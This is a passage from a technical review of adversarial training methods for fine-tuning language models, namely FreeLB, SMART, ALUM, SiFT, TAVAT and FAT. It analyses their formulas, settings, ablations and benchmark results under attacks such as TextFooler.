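The original FreeLB's scores vary widely between research groups. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that FreeLB scored 49.9% under TextFooler and 52.0% under BERT-Attack on AGNEWS. The TextFooler score is close to what Li and colleagues got from FreeLB++, and the BERT-Attack score is 10 points higher than theirs. On IMDB, the same paper gives FreeLB 28.9% under TextFooler, almost the same as Li and colleagues' 29.4%. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) finds that FreeLB and TAVAT give almost no benefit under TextFooler on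 SST-2, with scores of 10.3% and 11.0%, compared with 8.6% for ordinary training. Label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels and needs no search, reached 22.2%.

Differences in the attacks account for some of this. In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), FreeLB's accuracy on IMDB fell from 40.1% to 20.1% when TextFooler could choose from 50 candidates per word instead of 12. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022), ordinary BERT scored 0.8% on IMDB under TextFooler, which could change up to 15% of the words. Results can differ even under the same stated limits. Ordinary BERT scored 30.7% on IMDB in Zhu, Gu and colleagues' experiments and 10.3% in Li and colleagues', although both groups limited attackers to 50 synonyms and changes to 10% of the words, and required a similarity of at least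 0.84.

The gain from FreeLB to FreeLB++ is therefore more informative than either score alone, and two groups have found a large gain on IMDB. Even FreeLB's modest perturbations help somewhat on AdvGLUE, a less adaptive test that uses a fixed collection of adversarially altered GLUE texts, some written by people. Wu and colleagues measured an average AdvGLUE score of 37.6% for BERT with FreeLB and 35.4% without.

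It is also unclear how many successful attacks should count as the classifier's mistakes. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge individual substitutions from four attacks on BERT. They combined these judgements with a probabilistic analysis and estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks changed the meaning of the text. A defence may therefore gain accuracy under attack partly by giving the same answer even when the meaning has changed. Li and colleagues' similarity limit should remove some of these texts, but an automatic similarity score can't guarantee that the rest mean the same as the originals.

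## SMART: penalising changes in the output with one ascent step

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) looks for perturbations that change the model's output in any direction, whereas FreeLB and FreeLB++ look for ones that make the correct label less likely. It adds the size of that change to the ordinary training loss. A second term keeps the model's predictions close to those made with a running average of its earlier weights. Both terms are meant to stop a large pre-trained model from overfitting a small dataset.

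### The smoothness penalty

For n training texts with embeddings X_i and labels y_i, SMART minimises

$$\mathcal F(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(X_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_s\big(f_\theta(X_i+\delta),f_\theta(X_i)\big)\Big]$$

The term with L is the loss on clean text. The other term is the smoothness penalty, which Jiang and colleagues multiply by a weight λ of 1, 3 or 5. They limit δ in the maximum norm because a Euclidean radius would need different tuning for sentences of different lengths.

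For classification, ℓ_s is the symmetrised KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of label probabilities are:

$$\ell_s(P,Q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}+\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}=\sum_k(p_k-q_k)\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

For tasks with a numerical score, it is the squared difference between the two scores.

Suppose a two-label classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and a perturbation lowers it to 0.8, which gives a divergence of 0.081. If another perturbation raises the probability to 0.95, the label loss falls, but SMART still penalises the change because the divergence is 0.037.

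The penalty does not use the label. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 throughout the allowed region, FreeLB's loss is 1.6, so training works to correct the mistake, while SMART's penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero for a model that gives the same answer to every text. SMART therefore needs the clean loss for the model to learn the task, whereas FreeLB trains only on perturbed copies.

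### Why the search needs a random start

SMART can't start its search at the clean text, because the gradient of the divergence is zero there if the model is differentiable. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when δ = 0 because the two outputs are identical, so the clean text is a minimum. FreeLB++ can start there because the label loss usually has a non-zero gradient at the clean text.

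The two-label case shows what happens nearby. Let p be the probability of one label, m its margin over the other, and g the gradient of m with respect to the embeddings. If a perturbation changes these values to p′ and m′, the divergence simplifies to

$$\ell_s=(p'-p)(m'-m)\approx p(1-p)\,(g\cdot\delta)^2$$

and its gradient is approximately

$$\nabla_\delta\ell_s\approx 2p(1-p)\,(g\cdot\delta)\,g$$

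The gradient is zero at δ = 0. At almost any other nearby point, it points along g or directly opposite to it, depending on the sign of g·δ. Both directions change the output equally to this order of approximation, so one step from a small random start is enough to find a worst direction. The random start also determines whether the perturbation makes the correct label more or less likely.

With more labels, the divergence near the clean text is about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives, so the gradient at a random start v is about Hv. Multiplying by H stretches v most along the direction in which the output changes fastest. Power iteration finds that direction by repeatedly multiplying by H and rescaling the result.

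### Virtual adversarial training

In *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues used this argument to design the search that SMART adapts. They called the method virtual because it uses the model's own predictions in place of labels. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) had already introduced the idea and shown that replacing these predictions with the true label gives Goodfellow's form of adversarial training. Jiang and colleagues believe they were the first to use the penalty for fine-tuning pre-trained language models.

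Miyato and colleagues take the gradient at a random point 10⁻⁶ from the clean input, then scale it to the full Euclidean radius. They found that using more than one power iteration brought no substantial improvement. The number of labels may help explain this. With c labels, the output has c − 1 independent probabilities, so H has at most c − 1 non-zero eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches its main directions). With two labels, only one direction has a non-zero eigenvalue, and one iteration finds it.

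They also compared the search with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 6.67% with ordinary training, 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with virtual adversarial ones. The gap between random and virtual adversarial perturbations was much larger on handwritten digits when only 100 examples had labels, with errors of 6.81% and 1.36% respectively.

Miyato and colleagues explain that the search penalises the largest eigenvalue of H, while random noise penalises the sum of all the eigenvalues. Both of their image tasks have ten labels, but in a two-label task the largest eigenvalue equals the sum, so on average the two penalties differ only by a constant factor. For 40 tokens with 768 entries each, random noise would need a Euclidean radius about 175 times that of the search to give the same average penalty.

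The search's other claimed advantage is that its penalty varies less between draws. This still applies with two labels, where the penalty from a single random draw has a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean. Seven of the eight main GLUE tasks have two labels or a single numerical score, so the image results may overstate what the search adds in fine-tuning. The calculation holds only when perturbations are small enough for the quadratic approximation to be accurate.

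### The proximal term

SMART's other part limits how fast the model's predictions change during training. Each update approximately solves

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal F(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_s\big(f_\theta(X_i),f_{\tilde\theta_t}(X_i)\big),\qquad \tilde\theta_t=(1-\beta)\,\theta_t+\beta\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}$$

Here θ̃ is the running average of earlier weights, and μ, which Jiang and colleagues set to 1, controls the strength of the term. The term compares predictions on clean text rather than weights, so the weights can move freely as long as the predictions stay similar. Jiang and colleagues call this Bregman proximal point optimisation and relate it to trust-region methods, which restrict each update to a small neighbourhood.

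The SMART paper describes the running average as a way to speed up training, but the average is essential under the paper's settings, which use only one weight update before moving the reference point. Without the average, the reference would be the current model itself, and the divergence between a model and itself has zero gradient for the reason given above. The proximal term would then do nothing, apart from any effect of differences in dropout. The average lags behind the current model, so the term has a different model to pull towards.

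On small tasks the average lags far behind the current weights. Jiang and colleagues use β = 0.99 for the first 10% of updates and 0.999 after that. RTE has 2,500 training examples, so six epochs with a batch size of 32 take about 470 updates, and the starting weights still make up about 40% of the average at the end. On MNLI, which has 393,000 examples, the starting weights' share becomes negligible long before training ends.

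### The algorithm and its published settings

Jiang and colleagues use one ascent step, with ε = σ = 10⁻⁵ and η = 10⁻³, where η is the step size and σ the standard deviation of the starting noise. For each batch, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw every entry of δ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to δ, and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
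3. Add η times this normalised gradient to δ, and clip every entry to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the weights once on the clean loss, the smoothness penalty and the proximal term together.
5. Update the running average of the weights.

After normalisation the largest gradient entry is 1, so the step moves that entry by 10⁻³, or 100 times the radius. The clipping then brings it back to the edge. The same happens to most other entries. Unless the starting noise is more than three standard deviations from zero, any entry whose gradient is at least 4% of the largest ends at the edge, on the side given by the gradient's sign:

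$$\delta_i\approx\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$$

where g is now the gradient of the divergence. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, this would be true of about 96% of the entries in a 40-token text. The search is therefore almost the fast gradient sign method, with the random start needed only to obtain a gradient. The exact step size hardly matters as long as it is far above the radius.

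These perturbations are much smaller than FreeLB's. In a 40-token text with 768 entries per token, their Euclidean length is at most 0.0018, compared with FreeLB's radii of 0.15 to 0.6. In Zhu and colleagues' robustness test, the margin of a RoBERTa model with standard fine-tuning fell by roughly 5 per unit of radius. At that rate, SMART's perturbation would change the margin by about 0.01.

For a text that a two-label model classifies confidently, the penalty divided by the ordinary loss is about λ times the square of the change in margin. Even with λ = 5, the penalty is only about 1/2,000 of the ordinary loss. Taken literally, the published settings should give the smoothness penalty almost no effect, but Jiang and colleagues report that it helped.

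SMART's notes on tuning are also hard to reconcile with the formula. For small perturbations, the penalty grows in proportion to ε², so raising ε tenfold should have the same effect as raising λ a hundredfold. SMART reports only slight differences for ε between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, but describes the regularisation as unreasonably strong when λ reaches 100.

The released code may explain part of the puzzle. According to one GitHub user, the code adds the raw gradient, multiplied by the step size, to the noise and then divides the sum by its maximum norm. The published algorithm normalises the gradient before adding it. The order matters because the gradient is close to zero near the clean text. Another GitHub user measured the gradient step at around 10⁻¹³ and the noise at up to 10⁻⁵. A step that small would have no practical effect, so the search would only rescale random noise.

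Schneider's *smart pytorch* (2022), an independent implementation, uses the same order of operations and never clips to the radius. The largest entry in its perturbation of each token is near 1, which is 100,000 times the published radius and about ten times the median distance between nearest tokens in BERT-tiny. Nobody has shown that SMART's published results came from code that behaves this way. If the results did, the gains came from a penalty on fairly large random noise, which the later method R3F uses deliberately.

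### Results on ordinary text

With BERT-base, SMART improved the development score on all eight GLUE tasks that Jiang and colleagues tested in 2019. The largest gain was on RTE, where accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2%, or about 21 more correct answers out of 276. CoLA rose from 54.7 to 59.1 and MNLI from 84.5% to 85.6%, while SST-2 gained only 0.1 points.

For RoBERTa-large, they compared SMART with the results that Zhu and colleagues had published for FreeLB.

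| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| RTE | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| QNLI | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.1 |
| CoLA | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| STS-B | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.8 |

SMART leads on six of the eight tasks, but the MRPC comparison is doubtful. Jiang and colleagues list all three MRPC scores as F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, list the same 90.9 for ordinary RoBERTa as accuracy. If it is accuracy, the comparison mixes two measures, and SMART's accuracy of 89.2% is below the baseline's 90.9%. The leads on SST-2 and STS-B are also too small to mean much. On SST-2, SMART classifies only about two more sentences correctly.

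The RTE result looks less impressive on the test set, which has about 3,000 examples. The single SMART model scored 87.9% there, compared with 88.2% for an ensemble of ordinary RoBERTa models and 88.7% for a FreeLB ensemble. Ensembles have an advantage over a single model, but SMART's four-point lead over FreeLB on the development set does not appear in these test scores.

Jiang and colleagues also combined SMART with multi-task learning, which trains one model on several tasks before fine-tuning it on each. The resulting system, which was partly an ensemble, averaged 89.9 on the GLUE test set in December 2019. Google's T5, which had about 30 times as many parameters, scored 89.7.

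When labels were scarce, most of the accuracy gain came from multi-task learning. With 549 training examples from SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT reached 52.5% accuracy. Multi-task learning raised this to 82.1%, and adding SMART raised it to 82.7%. With the full 549,367 examples, adding SMART raised accuracy by 0.1 points. This fits the claim that SMART helps more when data are scarce, but even then it added less than a point.

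SMART also helped more on ambiguous texts. Five people had labelled each MNLI development example, and SMART improved RoBERTa more on examples where they disagreed more. This may be because SMART's penalty doesn't reward extreme confidence in one label.

### What each part contributes

Jiang and colleagues trained BERT-base with either the penalty or the proximal term removed. The MRPC row gives F1 scores.

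| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | Without the smoothness penalty | Without the proximal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

On MNLI, removing the penalty lowers the score by 0.8 points, and removing the proximal term lowers it by 0.2. The score is computed on about 10,000 development examples, so the 0.8-point drop is probably real, but the 0.2-point drop could be due to chance.

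On RTE, by contrast, the proximal term alone, which involves no perturbation, gives 7.3 of the 7.7 points that SMART gains, and the remaining 0.4 points amount to a single example. The penalty alone gives the full gain, so the two parts seem to fix the same problem. That problem may be unstable fine-tuning on a small dataset, which either part might prevent. SMART's largest improvement, which is on RTE, is therefore not evidence that adversarial search helps.

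Even the MNLI result supports only the penalty as a whole. It doesn't show how much the search contributes, because Jiang and colleagues' ablation doesn't compare the search with random noise of the same size.

A small replication had mixed results. In *BERTer*, a Stanford course project, Saligram and Lanpouthakoun (2024) trained BERT on three tasks at once, using SMART's penalty without the proximal term. Accuracy rose from 36.9% to 48.5% on paraphrase detection but fell from 31.4% to 25.3% on film-review sentiment, and the correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.199 to 0.123.

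This is weak evidence for or against SMART, because training had largely failed even without it. Several of the project's models gave the same answer for every pair of sentences. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would have scored about 63%, well above both models.

### Hard text written by people

Jiang and colleagues tested robustness on ANLI, a dataset that Nie, Williams and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). A paid writer saw a passage and a target label, and wrote a statement that the passage implied, contradicted or left open, depending on the label. The writer tried to make a model choose the wrong label, with up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people then checked that the writer's label was correct.

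In one example, the passage describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The writer stated that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The model classified this statement as following from the passage, although the two contradict each other.

The development and test sets contain only statements that the model in use at the time misclassified. The first round used BERT-large, and the next two used groups of RoBERTa models. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) notes that the BERT model therefore scores zero on the first round. The RoBERTa models score low but above zero on their own rounds, because each writer wrote against models picked at random from a group.

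Trained on ANLI and three similar datasets, RoBERTa-large scored 53.7% on the ANLI test set after ordinary fine-tuning and 57.1% with SMART. Nearly all of the 3.4-point gain came from ANLI's third round, where accuracy rose from 44.4% to 50.3%. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points in the second round and fell by 1.4 points in the first.

In their text, Jiang and colleagues give the gain as 7.4 points. They appear to have used a baseline of 49.7%, which is RoBERTa's score on only the part of the test set written by people whose work never appears in the training data.

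These scores don't measure accuracy under attack, because the writers targeted earlier models and nobody searched for statements that would fool the SMART-trained one. The statements are also new sentences that often require reasoning or background knowledge, rather than slightly altered versions of texts the model already classifies correctly.

SMART seems to have helped a little on ANLI, which contains text that similar models find difficult. Suitable training data helped far more. Nie and colleagues raised RoBERTa's score from 32.8% to 53.7% by adding ANLI's own training set to the other three training sets.

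### ALUM: the penalty in pre-training

Liu, Cheng and colleagues applied the smoothness penalty during pre-training on unlabelled text in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020). Their method, ALUM, drops the proximal term, which they found largely unnecessary if a period of ordinary training came first.

During pre-training, BERT learns to predict hidden words. Liu and colleagues argue that a label-free penalty suits this task because the hidden word is often only one of several good answers. For example, "large" may fit as well as the original "big". A label loss like FreeLB's would train the model to predict "big" throughout the neighbourhood of the text, while the smoothness penalty only trains it to keep its predictions similar there. They gave the penalty a weight of 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning.

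They trained BERT-base for a million steps and used the penalty in the second half. Since adversarial steps take longer, they also trained a model without the penalty for 1.6 million steps, which took about the same time. The table shows development scores after ordinary fine-tuning, with F1 for the two versions of the question-answering test SQuAD.

| Pre-training | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
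|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 |

In the equal-time comparison, ALUM loses about half of its apparent gain on SQuAD 1.1 but keeps a clear advantage on SQuAD 2.0. Liu and colleagues also continued pre-training RoBERTa-large for 100,000 steps. This raised its MNLI accuracy from 90.2% to 90.9% with the penalty and to 90.3% without it.

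On ANLI, they report that ALUM improved RoBERTa-large by 7.3 points over the same 49.7% baseline that Jiang and colleagues used. The gain over RoBERTa's score on the full test set is 3.3 points. Also using SMART for fine-tuning added 1.1 points on the development set.

It is again uncertain how much the search contributed. ALUM has the same radius, step size and starting noise as SMART, but the published algorithm adds η times the gradient without normalising it. Near the clean text the gradient is about Hv, so with η = 10⁻³ the step noticeably stretches the noise only along eigenvectors of H with eigenvalues in the hundreds or more. If H has no such eigenvalues, an implementation that followed the algorithm as printed would train on almost pure random noise. The equal-time comparison supports the penalty but doesn't separate the effect of adversarial perturbations from that of noise.

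### Scale-invariant fine-tuning in DeBERTa

A fixed radius affects words unequally, because the same perturbation is half as large relative to an embedding that is twice as long. He et al. report that embedding lengths vary more in larger models and that this makes adversarial training unstable in models with billions of parameters.

Scale-invariant fine-tuning (SiFT) normalises the word embeddings before perturbing them, and otherwise penalises changes in the output much as SMART does. The idea comes from layer normalisation, which rescales a vector's entries to mean zero and variance one. Normalising the vectors makes a perturbation of a given radius about equally large relative to each word's vector. Like the 2016 normalisation by Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, it also keeps the model from inflating its embeddings.

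With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa model, SiFT raised the average GLUE development score from 91.2 to 91.9. About three-quarters of the improvement came from RTE, CoLA and MRPC, which all have fewer than 10,000 training examples. RTE accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.5%, which is about seven more examples classified correctly.

Pengcheng He and colleagues write that normalisation substantially improves performance, especially for larger models. Their published results can't confirm this, because they compare SiFT with fine-tuning without perturbations rather than with the same penalty on unnormalised embeddings.

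They also used SiFT for DeBERTa's entry on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. In December 2020, DeBERTa became the first single model to exceed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, scoring 89.9 against 89.8. They give no SuperGLUE score without SiFT, but even a small gain from it could account for the 0.1-point lead. *A Novel DeBERTa-based Model for Financial Question Answering Task* (2022) later used SiFT in a competition system built on DeBERTa-v3.

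## TAVAT and FAT: token-level limits and remembered perturbations

FreeLB and SMART discard each perturbation after training on it and start the next search from random noise. Two later methods keep the perturbations and start new searches from them. Token-aware virtual adversarial training (TAVAT) stores a perturbation for every token in the vocabulary, to find better perturbations with the same number of passes. Fast adversarial training (FAT) stores one for every training text, so that it can use a single ascent step.

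### TAVAT's objections to FreeLB

Li and Qiu (2021), in *TAVAT*, argue that starting each perturbation search at random discards what earlier searches found. The same token recurs in many texts, and the direction that raises the loss may be similar each time. They also object that FreeLB sets one perturbation radius for the whole text, although some tokens matter much more to the answer than others.

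FreeLB can perturb tokens by different amounts even though they share a radius. Each ascent step follows the gradient of the whole text, so a token whose gradient is ten times as long as another's moves ten times as far. TAVAT divides the perturbation among tokens differently.

The argument about recurring tokens also has a gap, because the harmful direction depends on the label as well as the word. In a linear classifier with two labels, the direction that raises the loss for one label lowers it for the other. A perturbation stored for "film" after a favourable review could therefore make a hostile review easier to classify. Li and Qiu don't measure how often a word's harmful directions agree across examples.

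### The stored table and the scaling index

TAVAT keeps a table V with one perturbation for each token in the vocabulary, and fills it with small random numbers before training. For a text with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, the search starts from the stored vectors, so η₀ⁱ = V[wᵢ]. Each step then computes

$$\tilde\eta^{\,i}_{t}=n^i\left(\eta^i_{t-1}+\alpha\,\frac{g^i}{\|g^i\|}\right),\qquad n^i=\frac{\|\eta^i_{t-1}\|}{\max_j\|\eta^j_{t-1}\|},\qquad \eta_t=\Pi_{\|\eta\|_F\le\epsilon}(\tilde\eta_t)$$

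Here gⁱ is the part of the gradient for token i. Every token first moves by the same distance α. The scaling index nⁱ then shrinks each perturbation according to how long it was compared with the longest one in the text. Projection brings the whole set back within the radius. After K steps, the final vectors overwrite the old entries in the table.

TAVAT also runs FreeLB's ordinary search from a random start and trains on the sum of the two perturbations. As in FreeLB, it averages the weight gradients of all K passes. The word "virtual" in its name means only that the perturbed embeddings match no real text. TAVAT uses the true labels, unlike the virtual adversarial training that SMART adapts.

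### One batch with three tokens

Suppose a batch contains only the text "a dull film", with α = 0.1, ε = 0.25 and K = 2. For simplicity, the example omits the FreeLB part and assumes that every gradient points in the same direction as the current perturbation, so only lengths matter.

| | a | dull | film | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the table, used in pass 1 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.229 |
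| After a step of 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.200 | |
| Scaling index | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | |
| After scaling | 0.038 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.318 |
| After projection, used in pass 2 | 0.029 | 0.236 | 0.079 | 0.250 |
| After a step of 0.1 | 0.129 | 0.336 | 0.179 | |
| Scaling index | 0.125 | 1 | 0.33 | |
| After scaling | 0.016 | 0.336 | 0.060 | 0.341 |
| After projection, written to the table | 0.012 | 0.246 | 0.044 | 0.250 |

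The longest perturbation grows and the others shrink. The perturbation on "dull" starts with 76% of the total squared length and ends with 97%. The perturbation stored for "film" can recover if the word later appears in a text where that perturbation is among the longest.

The table omits the lengths of the gradients because the formula divides each token's gradient by its length. Even if "film" had the largest gradient of the three, its perturbation would still shrink relative to the other two. Li and Qiu write that tokens with larger gradients get looser limits, but their formula gives looser limits to tokens with longer perturbations.

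In the same example, if the stored vector for "dull" pointed in the direction that lowers the loss, two steps of 0.1 would only bring it back to zero. The model would then train in both passes on a version of "dull" that made the text easier for it.

TAVAT uses the last ascent step, which FreeLB computes but never trains on. It stores the resulting perturbation in the table and reuses it when the token next occurs. A common token may occur many times in one batch, and the published algorithm doesn't specify which occurrence's perturbation the table keeps.

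### What TAVAT adds to the cost

The table is as large as the model's embedding matrix. For BERT-base, that is 30,522 tokens with 768 numbers each, or about 23 million in total. TAVAT still makes K passes per batch, and Li and Qiu say it has no overhead compared with earlier methods. But in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, training took 18% to 62% longer with TAVAT than with FreeLB on three tasks.

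TAVAT's perturbations can also be larger than FreeLB's. Li and Qiu reused FreeLB's published radius and step size to make the comparison fair, but TAVAT applies the radius to each of its two perturbations separately, so their sum can be twice as long. Its steps are also longer, because TAVAT moves each token by α before scaling, while FreeLB moves the whole text by α. For a 40-token text, the TAVAT step is α√40 before scaling, or about 6.3α. Some of TAVAT's advantage over FreeLB may come from these larger perturbations and steps instead of from the table or the scaling index.

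### Results on ordinary text

The table compares the methods on BERT-base. Li and Qiu ran FreeLB themselves, without dropout, to get its development scores, and took its test scores from Zhu and colleagues.

| Task | Ordinary, dev. | FreeLB, dev. | TAVAT, dev. | FreeLB, test | TAVAT, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 63.5 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 71.0 |
| CoLA | 54.7 | 58.9 | 62.0 | 54.5 | 55.9 |
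| MRPC | 84.1 | 86.0 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 94.5 |
| STS-B | 89.2 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.8 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 89.6 | 89.5 |

TAVAT leads FreeLB on every development set, by 1.4 points on average. On the test sets, it leads on four tasks and trails on four, and its average score is 0.3 points higher.

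The paper's abstract says TAVAT raises BERT's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 80.9, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. The body of the paper gives the starting score as 79.3, but 78.3 is ordinary BERT's overall test score on the nine GLUE tasks. If TAVAT matched BERT on the ninth task, WNLI, the eight test scores that Li and Qiu report would bring its overall score to 79.7. To reach 80.9, it would have to gain about 11 points on WNLI, for which they give no result.

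Li and Qiu describe the development scores for ordinary fine-tuning as their own re-implementation, but on at least six tasks the scores match, to the last digit, the baseline that Jiang and colleagues published for SMART. If the scores come from that paper, differences in the training setup may account for part of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. This would not affect the comparison with FreeLB.

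TAVAT seems well suited to named entity recognition, in which the model labels each token as part of a person's name, a place and so on. On the CoNLL-2003 dataset, the F1 score was 95.2 with ordinary training, 94.9 with FreeLB and 95.4 with TAVAT. On OntoNotes, the scores were 87.8, 88.0 and 88.2. TAVAT scored highest on both, which fits Li and Qiu's argument, but the differences are small and the paper doesn't report variation between runs.

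### Which part helps

In one experiment, Li and Qiu removed the stored table, the token-level limits or both. In another, they kept table entries only for ordinary tokens or only for the special markers that BERT adds at the start of a text and at the end of each sentence.

| Stored table | Token-level limits | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | yes | 74.0 | 88.0 | 62.0 |
| Special markers only | yes | 73.5 | 87.0 | 61.0 |
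| Ordinary tokens only | yes | 73.0 | 86.5 | 60.6 |
| None | yes | 73.0 | 87.5 | 60.3 |
| All tokens | no | 72.5 | 87.0 | 59.5 |
| None | no | 70.0 | 86.0 | 57.5 |

The limits and the table together add four points on RTE, or about eleven more correct answers. Removing the limits lowers scores slightly more than removing the table does on all three tasks. But removing the table alone reduces the number of correct answers by only about three on RTE and two on MRPC, which could easily be chance.

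The last row should match FreeLB, and it does on RTE and MRPC. But on CoLA it shows 57.5, the score Li and Qiu report for FreeAT. They report 58.9 for FreeLB, and using that score would reduce the combined gain on CoLA from 4.5 points to 3.1.

A table of ordinary tokens did about as well as no table, while a table of the few special markers did slightly better. The differences are again small, but they don't support the idea that recurring words make the table useful. The markers occur in every text, so their stored perturbations are always recent, whereas the entry for a rare word may date from a much earlier version of the model.

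### Adding the table to an ordinary model

Li and Qiu also saved the finished table, added it to the embeddings of the original BERT and fine-tuned the model as usual. The columns show the task used for fine-tuning.

| Source of the table | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 63.5 | 84.1 | 54.7 |
| RTE | 72.0 | 84.8 | 59.0 |
| MRPC | 69.0 | 85.8 | 58.8 |
| CoLA | 70.0 | 85.7 | 60.1 |

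Every table helped on every task, and each worked best on the task it came from. Li and Qiu conclude that the tables contain some general information that improves the embeddings.

This result is surprising because each stored vector comes from a search for changes that make the model worse. The paper lacks a needed comparison with a table of random vectors of the same lengths. The RTE baseline of 63.5% is also unusually easy to beat. SMART's proximal term, which involves no perturbation, raised the same score to 70.8%.

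### TAVAT under attack

In Li and Qiu's own test, BERT trained with TAVAT had 15.8% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, compared with 13.6% for ordinary BERT. The figure for ordinary BERT comes from Jin and colleagues, so the two models probably differ in more than the use of TAVAT. TAVAT's clean accuracy is also uncertain, because the paper reports 98.9% with its attack results but 95.7% with its classification results. If 98.9% is correct, 16% of the reviews that the TAVAT model classified correctly were still classified correctly under attack, compared with 15% for ordinary BERT.

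The attack did have to change 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1%, and make 2,093 queries instead of 1,134. A limit on the number of changed words would have stopped many of these attacks. This may be why TAVAT did better in the benchmark of Li and colleagues, who allowed changes to at most 10% of the words in a review.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* compares TAVAT and FreeLB on four classification datasets with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Under TextFooler attacks, TAVAT was more accurate in 10 of the 12 combinations, and its average accuracy over all 12 was 1.6 points higher. TAVAT therefore seems to improve slightly on FreeLB while using somewhat more compute.

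### FAT: one step from last epoch's direction

*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) uses remembered perturbations to shorten the search for new ones. The preprint appeared in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025 as *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*. The published version keeps the method and main BERT results and adds a fourth dataset, results for RoBERTa and a study of training time.

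FAT remembers the perturbation δ′ that it found for the same training text in the previous epoch. The new search starts in that general direction and takes one step:

$$\delta_0=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,u\odot\mathrm{sign}(\delta'),\qquad u_{ij}\sim U(0,\epsilon_0),\qquad \delta=\delta_0+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_0)}{\|g(\delta_0)\|_F}$$

Here ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the matrices, and N is the number of entries. The initial perturbation keeps the sign of every entry in δ′ but draws a new random magnitude for each. Yang and colleagues set ε₀ = 0.05 and α = 0.2 and use no projection. FAT makes two passes per batch, one to compute the step and one to compute the weight gradient at δ.

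Apart from the initial perturbation, this is close to the single step that Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used in 2016. With these settings, the initial perturbation is typically 0.029 long, about a seventh of the length of the step. The memory therefore adds little to the final perturbation directly, and mostly changes where FAT computes the gradient.

FAT keeps its memory per text instead of per word, so the label and context are always the same when it reuses that memory. This avoids the main weakness of TAVAT's table but takes far more storage. IMDB's 25,000 training reviews average 268 words, which makes about 5 billion entries, 220 times as many as in TAVAT's table. FAT needs only the sign of each entry, so one bit per entry would be enough, or roughly 0.6 gigabytes in total.

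### The evidence for a single remembered step

FAT is based on two observations from 1,000 IMDB test reviews. Yang and colleagues compared two perturbations by measuring the share of entries with the same sign in both, which would be about 50% for unrelated perturbations.

The FAT paper first compared perturbations from single-step and multi-step searches, using models from successive epochs of ordinary fine-tuning and of PGD training. The signs of the two perturbations agreed in over 90% of their entries. If the entries follow a normal distribution, 90% agreement corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so the extra steps hardly change the perturbation's direction.

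They then ran single-step searches on the same reviews after each epoch of FAT. Between one epoch and the next, 77% to 97% of the signs stayed the same, which corresponds to cosine similarities from about 0.75 to almost 1.

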